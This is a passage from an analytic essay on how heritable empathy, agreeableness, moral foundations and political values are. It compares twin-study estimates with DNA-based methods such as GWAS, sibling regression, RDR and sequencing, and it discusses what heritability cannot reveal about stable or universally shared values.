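Twins may answer these questionnaires alike partly because they use rating scales in similar ways. In Haidt's large sample, the 20 relevance items had a reliability of 0.85 as a single scale, compared with 0.73 for the 20 judgement items. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.22 between relevance items and 0.12 between judgement items, though both sets covered the same five foundations. In the representative American sample, the average correlations were about 0.45 and 0.19, a much wider gap. Haidt explains that some people interpret the relevance question in a way that leads them to rate everything highly. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) confirmed that format matters. Across five samples totalling 464,229 people, a model of the questionnaire fitted much better once it allowed for the two kinds of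 item.

The general factor's 40% heritability could reflect either moral concern or acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. The 2022 paper interprets the factor as overall moral concern, but Zakharin and Bates had labelled a similar factor "general/acquiescence" the year before. PsyPost reports that they later found weaker moral foundations in British adults with higher cognitive ability. These adults may have fewer moral concerns, or they may give high ratings less readily. There is a similar doubt about the authoritarianism scale that Scarr and Weinberg used in Minnesota.

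Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually subtract each person's average rating from all of their answers. This removes the effect of a habit of giving high ratings, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care about values in general. Zakharin and Bates separated out a general factor, which works similarly, so their estimates for the individualising and binding domains should be less affected by rating habits than simple scores would be.

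Those domains may still overlap with politics. With six items per foundation, Haidt found that conservatism correlated at 0.55 with concern for authority and 0.54 with concern for purity. Correcting the first figure for the unreliability of the authority scale raises it to 0.63, so authority and ideology share about 40% of their variance. Twin studies put the heritability of ideology at around 40%, so some of the genetic influence on the binding domain is probably also genetic influence on ideology. Moral foundations theory treats the foundations as a cause of ideology, but Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith argued in 2019 that political beliefs predict moral foundations.

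Temperament is the most likely source of heritability in the individualising domain. Haidt argued that the null result from Australia was implausible because compassion is heritable and central to the care foundation, so concern for care should be heritable too. This argument is reasonable and fits the earlier twin studies of empathic concern. But it also means that a heritable score for care may reflect how strongly people feel for others rather than the moral principles they hold. Two people who both believe that cruelty is wrong can differ in how much it upsets them, and their answers to the questionnaire will differ accordingly.

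## Checking the twin estimates against DNA, 2009 to 2026

Twin and adoption researchers infer genetic influence from how people are related, without examining their DNA. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* recounts that by the early 2000s, geneticists could start looking for the particular genes behind a trait. This offered an independent check on the twin results. If genes account for half of the differences in kindness, researchers should be able to find some of the DNA variants responsible, and the combined effects of all such variants should come close to the twin estimates.

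### Single genes for empathy and helping

Early studies tested one "candidate" gene at a time, usually chosen for its role in the brain. Two common choices were DRD4 and OXTR. DRD4 is the gene for a receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. OXTR is the gene for the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. In 2009 Sarina Rodrigues and colleagues reported that, among about 200 students, those with one version of OXTR described themselves as more empathic and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. In 2014 Uzefovsky and colleagues reported a link between DRD4 and cognitive empathy that differed between men and women. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) cites this result among several candidate-gene findings.

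Studies of this size can easily mislead. With 200 people, a result is statistically significant only if the variant appears to explain at least about 2% of the variance, so significant results exaggerate any true effect smaller than that. Researchers could also test several genes, several measures of empathy and each sex separately, which made false positives more likely.

The effects faded as samples grew. When Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and Marinus van IJzendoorn pooled the research on OXTR and social behaviour in 2014, they found no overall effect. Warrier and colleagues then analysed 46,861 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. A common variant that explained 0.1% of the variance in empathy would have had about a 90% chance of passing their strict test in a sample that large, but no variant in the genome passed. The OXTR variant is therefore very unlikely to explain 2% of the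 variance. The result is weaker evidence against an effect of DRD4, because most studies of that gene compared people by how many times a longer stretch of DNA repeats, which this kind of study measures poorly. But Warrier and colleagues found that much the same variants mattered in men and women (a genetic correlation of 0.82, with a standard error of 0.16), so an effect that depends on sex would be an exception.

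### Searching the whole genome

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the whole genome instead of testing genes chosen in advance. Researchers measure single-letter differences in DNA, called SNPs, at hundreds of thousands of points and infer millions more from nearby SNPs. They then test whether people with one version of each SNP score higher on the trait. Warrier and colleagues tested nearly ten million SNPs. At the usual 5% level, about half a million would look significant by chance alone, so geneticists accept a SNP only if the probability of so strong a result by chance is below about one in 20 million.

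Few genetic effects on behaviour are large enough to pass the significance threshold. The strongest associations in the empathy study explained at most 0.016% of the variance after correction for the tendency of chance to inflate the top results. Reliably detecting an effect that small would require about 250,000 people. Small effects are also more common in other traits. According to a meeting summary from NHGRI (2019), the US genome research institute, geneticists had by April 2018 found almost 5,000 common variants with small effects and only 111 with large ones.

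Researchers can still estimate how much all the common variants explain together, without knowing which ones matter. This share is the SNP heritability. One method compares thousands of unrelated people, some of whom happen to have slightly more DNA in common than others. If the more similar pairs also have more similar scores, genes probably contribute. The method that Warrier and colleagues used, LD score regression, needs only the results of a GWAS. Neighbouring variants tend to travel together from parent to child, so a variant with many such neighbours picks up their effects as well as its own. If thousands of variants influence a trait, those with more neighbours should show stronger associations on average:

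average χ² = 1 + bias + N × h² × ℓ / M

Here χ² measures the strength of a variant's association, N is the number of people, M is the number of variants, and ℓ (the LD score) measures how much neighbouring variation a variant picks up. The slope gives the SNP heritability, h². Differences in ancestry between high and low scorers raise χ² by roughly the same amount for all variants, so they mostly affect the bias term.

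The SNP heritability of empathy was 11% (standard error 1.4%), measured with 40 scored questions about emotional and cognitive empathy. Hatemi, Smith and colleagues had found a heritability of 32% in twins using 18 of the same questions, and a meta-analysis that Warrier and colleagues cite gives 35% for empathy and prosocial behaviour. Common variants therefore account for about a third of the twin estimate. The fraction is 23% for emotional empathy and 41% for cognitive empathy when the 11% is compared with the later meta-analysis of twins. Unreliable answers cannot explain much of the shortfall, because people who took the questionnaire twice got similar scores (a correlation of 0.83). Correcting for the unreliability would raise the 11% only to about 13%.

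The study also supports the distinction between the two kinds of empathy. The genetic correlation between the questionnaire and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes was only 0.18. So people whose genes incline them to describe themselves as empathic are only slightly more likely to have genes that help them recognise what others feel.

### Agreeableness and the missing heritability

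Of the "Big Five" personality traits, agreeableness is closest to prosociality. Agreeable people tend to be considerate, trusting and cooperative. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and Liu, 2024) combined agreeableness data on 252,749 people from a sample of American military veterans and earlier studies. It found the first three places in the genome with a significant link to the trait. But agreeableness had an SNP heritability of only 4.1%, the lowest of the five traits. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, had the highest, at 7.8%.

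A larger study, published in *Nature* in September 2026, combined 46 groups of participants and covered about 600,000 people for agreeableness. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* reports that the study confirmed the low estimates from earlier research, roughly 5% to 15% for personality, compared with about 50% from twin studies. Larger studies have raised the estimates for many traits, but Brent Roberts, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, told Live Science that personality had looked different from the start.

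The same study found that variants had the same effects within families as among unrelated people. If agreeable parents passed on certain variants and also created a home that made children agreeable, those variants would seem to have larger effects among unrelated people than between siblings. The result therefore suggests that the small genetic signal is real and comes from the child's own genes. But the comparison can detect only parental influences that are correlated with the variants studied, and those variants explain little of the parents' own personalities. Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, therefore went somewhat too far when he concluded that the team had basically ruled out simple social processes by which parents directly influence personality.

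The gap between these figures and the twin estimates, called the "missing heritability", is about 24 percentage points for self-reported empathy and about 45 for agreeableness. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes missing heritability from "hiding" heritability, which comes from variants whose effects are too small for a GWAS to detect individually. Larger GWAS will find more of those variants, but they won't close the gap between SNP heritability and estimates from relatives. Rare variants, which a GWAS largely misses, might explain that gap. Alternatively, relatives may be alike for reasons other than additive genetic effects, such as shared surroundings or combinations of genes.

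### Three further methods

Visscher, Medland and colleagues (2006), in *Assumption-Free Estimation of Heritability from Genome-Wide Identity-by-Descent Sharing between Full Siblings*, showed how to estimate heritability without comparing identical and fraternal twins. Brothers and sisters inherit half of their DNA in common on average, but chance makes the figure higher for some pairs and lower for others. In one sample that Barry and colleagues cite, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points. Sibling regression uses this variation. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* (2021) gives the formula for the average pair, and for pairs who share a fraction π of their DNA it becomes

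r = C + π × h²

If h² is 0.40 and C is 0.10, sibling pairs who share 54% of their DNA should correlate at 0.316, and pairs who share 46% at 0.284. Both kinds of pair grow up in one family, and parents don't know which kind they have, so the unequal treatment that critics suspect in identical twins can't explain the difference. But the difference is so small that a useful estimate requires hundreds of thousands of pairs. With 20,000 pairs, the standard error of h² is about 0.2. The method also assumes that siblings do not systematically influence each other.

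Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) extends the idea beyond siblings. With DNA from both sets of parents, researchers can calculate how closely related any two people should be on average. Chance in inheritance makes them slightly more or less related than that, and RDR measures whether people who are more related than expected are also more alike. Almost all the pairs come from different families, so siblings' influence on each other hardly affects the estimates. It is difficult to find enough people whose parents have also given DNA. Barry and colleagues warn that assortative mating and effects of gene combinations can distort the estimates.

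Whole-genome sequencing reads nearly all of a person's DNA, including rare variants that a GWAS misses. Researchers then compare unrelated people, as they do for SNP heritability, to measure directly how much rare variants add. But this method relies on differences between families, so if people with similar DNA also tend to live in similar places, the effects of place can look genetic.

The methods also differ in how much of the effect of gene combinations they capture. Siblings who share 54% of their DNA share about 0.54², or 29%, of the effects that depend on two variants together, while siblings who share 46% share 21%. The difference is 8 points, the same as for additive effects, so sibling regression captures two-variant effects in full. It captures about three quarters of three-variant effects. Two strangers share hardly any combinations, so RDR and sequencing miss nearly all of these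 effects.

| Method | People compared | Can surroundings inflate it? | Does it count gene combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin study | Identical and fraternal twins | Yes, if identical twins' surroundings are more alike | Yes, and can count them more than once |
| Sibling regression | Siblings who share more or less DNA | Hardly, unless siblings influence each other | Mostly |
| RDR | People whose parents' DNA is known | Hardly | Hardly |
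| Sequencing | Unrelated people | Yes, through region and ancestry | Hardly |

### Results from Iceland, sibling pairs and the UK Biobank

Researchers in Iceland introduced relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) in 2018 with data on 54,888 people. They estimated a heritability of 55% for height and 17% (standard error 9 points) for education. For the nine traits that also had estimates from Swedish twins, the twin estimates averaged 33 percentage points higher. The study's 14 traits were mostly physical, such as cholesterol and blood measurements, and none concerned personality.

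In *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* (2025), Loic Yengo and his colleagues applied sibling regression to 14 traits in people of several ancestries. One was a personality item about whether people prefer to talk or listen, with an estimated heritability of 0.48 ± 0.13. If 0.13 is a standard error, only about 45,000 pairs can have answered the item. The estimate is close to what twin studies find for personality and far above the SNP heritability of extraversion, which Gupta and colleagues put at 5.1%. The study also found that the shared environment had a significant influence on behaviour, which may have inflated estimates from comparisons between families.

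Earlier estimates of heritability from whole genomes had used only about 25,000 people. Wainschtein and colleagues analysed sequences from 347,630 unrelated participants of European ancestry, which the UK Biobank, a large health study, had released in 2023. The analysis covered about 40 million variants, including rare ones found in only one of every several thousand copies of the genome. For the same 34 traits, they also estimated the pedigree heritability, which is based on relatives, from 171,446 pairs in the Biobank. The two estimates can be compared fairly because both use the same questionnaires and measurements.

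On average, sequencing captured 88% of the pedigree heritability in the Biobank, with common variants accounting for 68% and rare ones for 20%. For 15 traits with precise estimates, the sequencing and pedigree estimates did not differ significantly. The share for rare variants may be a little high, because the team had chosen traits for which rare variants seemed to matter.

But heritability averaged only 0.28 by sequencing and about 0.33 by pedigree, compared with 0.49 in twin studies of all traits. The 88% is a share of the pedigree estimate, not of the twin estimate. Neuroticism, the only personality trait among the 34, had a heritability of 0.19 by sequencing and 0.21 by pedigree, less than half the usual twin estimate.

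Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that partisans on both sides agreed that the study had resolved the missing heritability debate but disagreed on how. Those who compare the sequencing estimates with pedigree estimates can say that geneticists have found most of the heritability, while those who compare them with twin estimates can say that about half of it never existed.

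### Are the twin estimates inflated?

The geneticist Sasha Gusev takes the second view in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. RDR, sibling regression and sequencing each gave an average heritability of about 30%, even though they rely on different assumptions and used data from different people. Twin studies of the same traits gave 50% to 60%. Gusev concludes that twin studies roughly double the true heritability, most likely because identical twins' surroundings are more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect these traits.

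Gusev's case against rare variants is strong because sibling regression already includes them. Siblings who inherit the same stretch of DNA share every variant on it. When Wainschtein and colleagues added variants too rare for their main analysis, average heritability barely changed, though they caution that the method may not work well for such variants. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013), which covers 23 traits, also attributes the extra similarity of close relatives mainly to their shared environment.

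The case against gene combinations is weaker. Gusev argues that if they mattered much, sibling regression should give higher estimates than RDR, and the two averages are nearly the same. But the averages cover mostly different traits, as Gusev acknowledges. For the traits that appear in both the sibling study and the sequencing study, the picture is less uniform:

| Trait | Sibling regression | Sequencing |
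|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Ever having smoked | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Number of children | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The methods give different estimates for the two behaviours, smoking and number of children, but not for the disease. The gap is about three standard errors for smoking and less than two for number of children. Differences between the American company's customers and the British volunteers could explain both gaps, and a different statistical scale could also explain the one for smoking. Estimates for body mass index differ too, at 39% to 55% from sibling regression but 29% to 34% from RDR and sequencing, which Gusev takes as a sign of interactions. The methods therefore agree less closely on behaviour than the averages suggest.

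Nivard suggested to Live Science that twins may also rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics. If identical twins do this more than fraternal twins, perhaps because people tell them how alike they are, the estimate of A would be too high. Wanting to be like one's twin could affect answers about kindness as easily as answers about sociability. Tests of the equal environments assumption provide little evidence of large effects of this kind, but few of them concern self-descriptions.

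### Or are the new estimates too low?

Those who trust the twin studies, often called hereditarians, can reply that the pedigree estimates in the Biobank were low too. Sequencing recovered most of the heritability estimated from relatives on the same measures, so the measures or the volunteers may explain the low estimates. Large biobanks favour brief questionnaires, and random measurement error lowers every estimate of heritability. Height, which is easy to measure, had a pedigree heritability of 0.88, about as high as in twin studies.

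Measurement error explains the gap between twin and DNA estimates better for some traits than for others. It cannot explain the gap for body mass index, which is nearly as easy to measure as height but has a heritability of 65% to 75% in twin studies and about half that by sequencing. For neuroticism, the Biobank's questions would have to be less than half as reliable as those in a typical twin study, because twins' questionnaires contain error too. The same objection applies to empathy, where the GWAS used a longer version of the questionnaire than the twin study did. Measurement error is a more plausible explanation for agreeableness, but even if the measures had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for it would raise the SNP heritability only from 4% to 8%, which would still leave most of the gap.

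Sequencing can also give estimates that are too high. Gusev reports estimates of 48% for education and 61% for a short intelligence test before any correction for ancestry or birthplace. With the fullest correction, they fell to between 32% and 35%. The largest sibling regression for education, with about 80,000 pairs, gave only 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Political attitudes also differ between regions, and spouses are more alike in them than in most other traits, so a high estimate for conservatism from unrelated people would need the same check.

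### Combinations of genes

In *Heritability*, Byrnes gives another explanation for personality, in which the twin studies and the DNA studies are both right. Genes influence many features of the brain, and a person's character depends on how these features combine. For example, a variant that makes people more sensitive to others' distress might make a calm person more helpful and an anxious person more inclined to walk away. Averaged over thousands of people, such a variant would seem to do almost nothing. Identical twins would still be much alike because they share the whole combination.

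This would explain why personality looks less than half as heritable in family and adoption studies as in twin studies, and why the Colorado adoptees hardly resembled their birth parents. It also fits the low correlations between fraternal twins for empathy and nurturance in the London study, and the high sibling-regression estimate for preferring to talk, since that method counts genetic combinations. But that estimate comes from a single item and has a wide margin of error, and the true heritability would have to be well below 0.25 to be clearly inconsistent with it.

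Two explanations of the gap between twin and DNA estimates exactly fit the usual twin correlations for personality, 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. Suppose additive genetic effects account for 0.20 of the variance, roughly what Wainschtein and colleagues found for neuroticism. If gene combinations explain the gap and fraternal twins share a quarter of their effects, the twin equations give a non-additive share of 0.19 and a shared-environment share (C) of 0.08. If instead something makes only identical twins more alike, it must add 0.14 to their correlation, and C must be 0.13. Adoption studies of personality find little influence of the home, which slightly favours the explanation with the smaller C.

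The problem is harder for agreeableness. If additive effects account for only 0.05 of the variance, the same equations require a shared-environment estimate (C) of 0.13 with gene combinations and about 0.20 without them. Both figures are higher than adoption studies suggest. Poor measurement is probably hiding part of the additive effects, with either gene combinations or inflated twin correlations accounting for the rest.

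### What each explanation predicts for prosocial traits

The explanations lead to different predictions for the empathy questionnaire. Its twin heritability is about 0.35 and its SNP heritability 0.11. If rare variants add as much as they did on average in the Biobank, sequencing should give about 0.14. The last column gives the correlation to expect between an adopted child and a birth parent:

| If this is the main cause of the gap | Sequencing or RDR | Sibling regression | Birth parent and adopted child |
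|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated twin estimates | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Combinations of genes | 0.14 | Up to 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Poor measures or missed variants | Up to 0.35 with better data | Up to 0.35 with better data | Up to 0.18 |

Sibling regression is the most useful test because, unlike sequencing and adoption studies, it can distinguish inflated twin estimates from the effects of gene combinations. If the twin estimates are inflated, the heritability of altruism might be a quarter or less, rather than the half or so that Rushton and colleagues reported. If gene combinations matter most, their estimate might be about right, but altruistic parents would pass on little of their altruism through their genes.

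By late 2026 researchers had tested few relevant traits within families. For the Big Five, including agreeableness, they had found that common variants have the same effects within families as between them, but common variants explain only a small part of the variance. Sibling regression had produced an estimate for the item on talking and listening, though that item measures sociability more than kindness. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues found that DNA scores for education and cognitive performance predicted which of two siblings was more socially liberal and less authoritarian. This is evidence that some genetic influence on political views is not due to family background alone, but it does not show how heritable those views are.

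No sibling regression, RDR or sequencing estimate seems to exist for empathy, helping, generosity in money games, moral foundations, personal values or political ideology. The twin estimates for these traits therefore lack the independent check that those for height and education have had. Distinguishing a heritability of 0.14 from one of 0.35 by sibling regression would take about 160,000 sibling pairs who all answered the same questionnaire. This is feasible, since Yengo and his colleagues worked with 23andMe, which has already given the empathy questionnaire to tens of thousands of its customers.

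## What heritability leaves open about stable and shared values

A heritability estimate does not explain why someone who is unusually generous at 25 tends to still be generous at 50, or why nearly all parents care whether their children survive. Researchers can study how character persists by testing the same twins more than once. Values that nearly everyone shares are harder to study with twins, because the twin method can only analyze differences between people.

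### Testing the same twins twice

Psychologists usually measure stability as the correlation between people's scores at two ages. This correlation is high when people keep their positions relative to one another, even if the average changes. Researchers divide it into genetic and environmental parts by comparing one twin's score at the first age with the other twin's score at the second.

Suppose that women's scores for concern about others at 20 and at 30 correlate at 0.60. One twin's score at 20 correlates with her sister's score at 30 at 0.45 among identical twins and 0.225 among fraternal twins. As in the ordinary twin formulas, doubling the difference between these two correlations gives the part of the 0.60 due to additive genetic effects, which is 0.45. Genes therefore account for 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the stability. Because they account for all of the identical twins' correlation,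 the shared environment contributes nothing. The remaining 0.15 comes from non-shared influences that persist from 20 to 30.

Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, express the same division in terms of the shares of variance at each age:

stability = √(A₁ × A₂) × rA + √(E₁ × E₂) × rE

The genetic correlation, rA, measures how far the same genetic influences operate at both ages, and rE does the same for the non-shared environment. In the example, heritability is 0.5 at both ages and rA is 0.9, so the genetic term is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The environmental term is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. rA can be below 1 even though a person's DNA stays the same, because some genes may matter at one age and not at another. Likewise, rE can be below 1 even if a person stays in the same marriage for decades, because the marriage's effect on them may fade.

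The genetic share of stability can fall even if genes contribute as much as before. If rE in the example rose from 0.3 to 0.7, stability would rise to 0.80 and the genetic share would fall to 56%. Measurement error also makes the effects of experiences look less lasting than they are. Errors on two occasions are unrelated, so they add to E without adding to stability. If error makes up 0.2 of the variance at each age, experiences make up only 0.3, and their true correlation over time is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.

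As in other twin comparisons, if identical twins influence each other more than fraternal twins do, their lasting similarity will look genetic.

### Why personality settles with age

Personality becomes more stable as people grow up. In an earlier review of 152 studies, which Briley and Tucker-Drob cite, correlations between personality measurements seven years apart rose from about 0.3 in early childhood to 0.6 by early adulthood and 0.7 later in life. The psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared this to height. Teenagers change rank in height because their growth spurts come at different ages, and the ranking settles when they stop growing. If personality matures in the same way, stability should rise because genetic influences settle. Brent Roberts and others argued instead that stability rises because adults settle into jobs, relationships and a sense of who they are, so the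 influences on them stop changing.

To test these theories, Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 longitudinal studies of 21,057 pairs of siblings, most of them twins, from infancy to old age. The table shows the contributions that their fitted curves imply for two tests about five and a half years apart:

| Age at first test | Genetic contribution | Environmental contribution | Stability | Genetic share |
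|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 55% |

The genetic contribution to stability hardly changes after early childhood, so the environment accounts for nearly all of the rise in stability with age. The genetic contribution stays level because the genetic correlation rose from about 0.55 in infancy to nearly 1 at age 30, while heritability fell from almost 70% near birth to around 40% in adulthood. For children's prosocial behaviour, however, heritability seems to rise with age. McCrae and Costa were right that genetic influences settle by about 30 and are the largest single source of stability, but Roberts was right that people become more stable as they get older mainly because of their environment.

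A 1993 study of Minnesota twins attributed about 80% of personality's stability over ten years to genes, and for a long time it was almost the only evidence. The meta-analysis lowers that estimate to between a half and two thirds in adulthood.

The main conclusion still held, though less strongly, when Briley and Tucker-Drob used only self-reports. In that analysis, the genetic contribution to stability rose by 0.14 from age nine onwards and the environmental contribution by 0.31, so genes accounted for nearly a third of the rise. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, was slightly less stable than the others, but the differences between traits were trivial. Most of the participants were probably white, from places such as Minnesota and northern Europe.

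The environment could keep people's values stable either because their job, spouse and friends stay the same or because something that happened years ago had a lasting effect. Repeated questionnaires cannot separate these explanations, although people's values should change after a move or divorce only if the first is correct. If people choose their surroundings partly because of their genes, the stabilising effect of those surroundings counts as genetic.

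### Empathy and attitudes over time

The meta-analysis leaves out the shared environment because studies of personality rarely find that it has an effect. The meta-analysis is therefore a poor guide to children's empathy and to political attitudes, where the home may matter. In a model without the shared environment, most of any lasting influence of the home would appear as genetic influence.

Knafo and colleagues, who watched the Colorado toddlers at four ages, found that the shared environment contributed to the stability of empathy, the non-shared environment to change, and genes to both. A source's contribution to stability between two ages cannot exceed the square root of the product of its shares of the variance at those ages. For the average empathy score between 14 and 20 months, their estimates put this limit at zero for genes, because estimated heritability at 14 months was zero,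 and at 0.38 for the shared environment. Between 24 and 36 months, the limits were 0.24 for genes and 0.15 for the shared environment. A child's empathy may therefore persist for different reasons at one and at three, though the estimates are too imprecise to show this firmly.

Knafo and Plomin found a similar pattern in parents' ratings of British twins. Some genetic effects on prosocial behaviour lasted from one age to the next, and new ones appeared as the children grew. Genes can therefore help explain why a child's helpfulness changes, as well as why it stays the same.

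The best evidence on adult attitudes is the Danish study, in which genes and environment both helped to keep twins' ideology stable, as they do for adult personality. The size of the genetic share is less certain because it depends on the disputed heritability of ideology. If heritability is the same at both ages, the genetic contribution to stability cannot exceed it. With a heritability of 0.40, the average in the largest pooled study, and the two-year stability of 0.75 found in young Australians, genes could account for at most 53% of the stability. But if the apparent effect of the home comes from similarity between partners, heritability could be as high as 0.58, and the limit would be 77%.

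Comparable evidence on values is scarce. Several studies in the meta-analysis measured traditionalism, but Briley and Tucker-Drob grouped the results by Big Five trait and gave no separate figure for it. The Australian twins' moral foundations scores were unstable, at least partly because the questionnaires were so short, which left little stability to divide between genetic and environmental influences. Until researchers give the same twins a longer questionnaire several times, the personality results are the best available basis for guessing about values.

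### Genes that everyone shares

None of these methods applies to a value that everyone holds equally, because people who do not differ have no ranking in which to keep or lose their places. Byrnes makes the same point about heritability in *Heritability*, using the number of arms people have. People hardly differ in this number, and most of the differences come from accidents. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people have lost an arm in an accident, and 20 have one arm because of a rare genetic variant. Genetic differences then account for 20/1,020, or about 2%, of the variance, although genes direct the growth of arms in everyone. If safer machinery had prevented 900 of the accidents, heritability would be 20/120, or about 17%, without any change in how arms develop.

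Learned traits can have low heritability too. Byrnes also points out that native languages would vary just as much if everyone had the same DNA, so the heritability of native language is zero. Concern for one's children could be universal because it is innate, like having two arms, or because everyone learns it, like the language in a country where everyone speaks the same one. A twin study would find little heritable variation in either case.

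In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that evolution should leave little heritable variation in the basic design of the mind. A complex adaptation such as the eye depends on many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose two equally common designs for a brain circuit each require ten genes. If the genes are inherited independently, only one sperm or egg in 1,024 will contain all ten genes for a particular design. Most children would get a mixture that fits neither design, so natural selection should spread one design to nearly everyone.

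Even men and women, whose reproductive organs are complex and different, carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch selects which one develops. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that the heritable differences between people are mostly minor variations on a shared design. For empathy, this would mean that everyone inherits much the same machinery for responding to distress, while genetic differences affect how easily another person's distress activates it. A twin study would detect only the differences in sensitivity.

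The argument implies that complex adaptations will show little heritable variation in their basic structure. Finding little heritable variation in a particular value does not show that the value depends on such an adaptation, because a universally learned habit would also show little heritable variation.

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that dividing variance between genes and environment is not the same as finding out what causes a trait. When genes and environment act together, their shares of the variance depend on which genes and which environments are common. Suppose children share with strangers only if they carry a certain gene and attend a certain kind of school. Heritability is then 100% in a population where every child attends such a school, because only the gene makes a difference between children, and zero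 in a population where every child carries the gene, because only the school does. The process in each child is the same in both populations, and in a child who shares, neither cause contributed more than the other.

High heritability does not show how genes affect a trait either. Byrnes quotes an example devised by the sociologist Christopher Jencks and retold by Turkheimer. In an imaginary society, people despise red-haired children. Their mothers feed them poorly, other children bully them and schools discriminate against them. They grow up with many problems, perhaps including low IQ scores. The genes for red hair would then look like genes for low IQ, and a twin study would correctly report that they contribute to its heritability. But the effect would disappear if people treated red-haired children like everyone else. Similarly, if adults demanded more help from tall children, height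 genes would add to the heritability of helpfulness.

Heritability is still meaningful. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, defends the usual reading of heritability as a measure of how genetic a trait is against Turkheimer's objection that every trait needs both genes and an environment. Morris replies that when people ask how genetic a trait is, they are always asking how far genetic differences explain differences within some population they have in mind. This is a fair account of what people mean when they ask whether generosity is genetic. But someone who asks why humans care about their children at all is not asking about differences between humans, so a heritability estimate from human twins is the wrong statistic.

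### A culture that everyone shares

As with genes that everyone shares, twin studies cannot detect the effects of culture that everyone shares. A law, a television programme or a moral rule that affects every family equally adds the same amount to everyone's score, which leaves the correlations between twins unchanged. C, the estimate of shared environmental influence, therefore omits its effect, however large.

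Attitudes to same-sex marriage show how large such an influence can be. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise these marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. If attitudes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both years, and everyone above a fixed point on the scale says yes, the average must have moved by about 1.17 standard deviations. The average American in 2023 was then more supportive than about 88% of Americans had been in 1996. Genes cannot have changed nearly enough in 27 years to explain this, so the shift was almost entirely environmental.

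A twin study would not necessarily show any of it. Suppose that researchers had studied twins in each year and found the same shares both times. If they then combined the two samples in equal numbers, without correcting for the year, the results would be:

| Sample | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins tested in 1996 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Twins tested in 2023 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both samples together | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

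In the combined sample, C doubles because both twins in a pair answered in the same year, so the change in public opinion makes them more alike than two people picked at random. Researchers would normally correct for the year, which would take C back to 0.20 and remove the largest environmental influence on the attitude from the results. Similarly, in a sample with a wide range of ages, differences between generations can raise C because twins grow up in the same period, and the usual correction for age removes that effect.

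The change would not necessarily affect measures of stability either. If everyone's attitude had moved by the same amount, people's positions relative to one another would be the same, and the correlation between 1996 and 2023 could have been very high. A person's views can therefore change considerably over 27 years and still count as perfectly stable by this measure.

The same reasoning applies to values that have not changed. Nearly every child learns from parents, teachers and stories that it is wrong to hurt people for fun. If children needed this teaching to become considerate, but every family provided about the same amount, C for consideration would still be zero. The low estimates of C for altruism in the London study are therefore evidence only about the differences between those twins' homes, and do not show that children would grow up altruistic without being taught.

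### When culture changes the heritability

Cultural change can also alter heritability. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that researchers should try to predict these changes instead of treating the environment as a fixed background. New practices appear, spread and sometimes become universal, and each stage can alter how much people's environments differ. A practice can also mask a genetic effect by compensating for it, or unmask one by letting it have more influence.

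Their simplest example is skin cancer. Fair skin raises the risk, so heritability should be high in a sunny country where people vary in skin colour and nobody uses sunscreen. As sunscreen, hats and screening spread, skin colour matters less, and heritability should fall. Tanning salons would have the opposite effect. Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no tests of these predictions.

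They have better evidence for reading. A 2008 study compared the reading and spelling scores of twins in Australia, where formal teaching begins in kindergarten, with those of twins in Sweden and Norway, where it begins a year later:

| Twins | Heritability in kindergarten | Heritability in Grade 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Sweden and Norway | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Before Grade 1, some of the Scandinavian parents had taught their children to read and others had not, so differences between homes mattered a great deal. Once schools taught everyone, the shared-environment component (C) fell by almost as much as heritability rose, though the children's genes had not changed. The high heritability of reading in Grade 1 therefore partly reflects how evenly the schools teach.

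The number of children people have is an example closer to values. Its heritability rose considerably in the United States in the mid-twentieth century. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that as more choices became acceptable, people's own inclinations had more influence on whether they had children. The same could happen with moral attitudes. When nearly everyone condemns same-sex marriage, even tolerant people may go along with the majority, and their temperament may affect their answers only once disagreement is safe.

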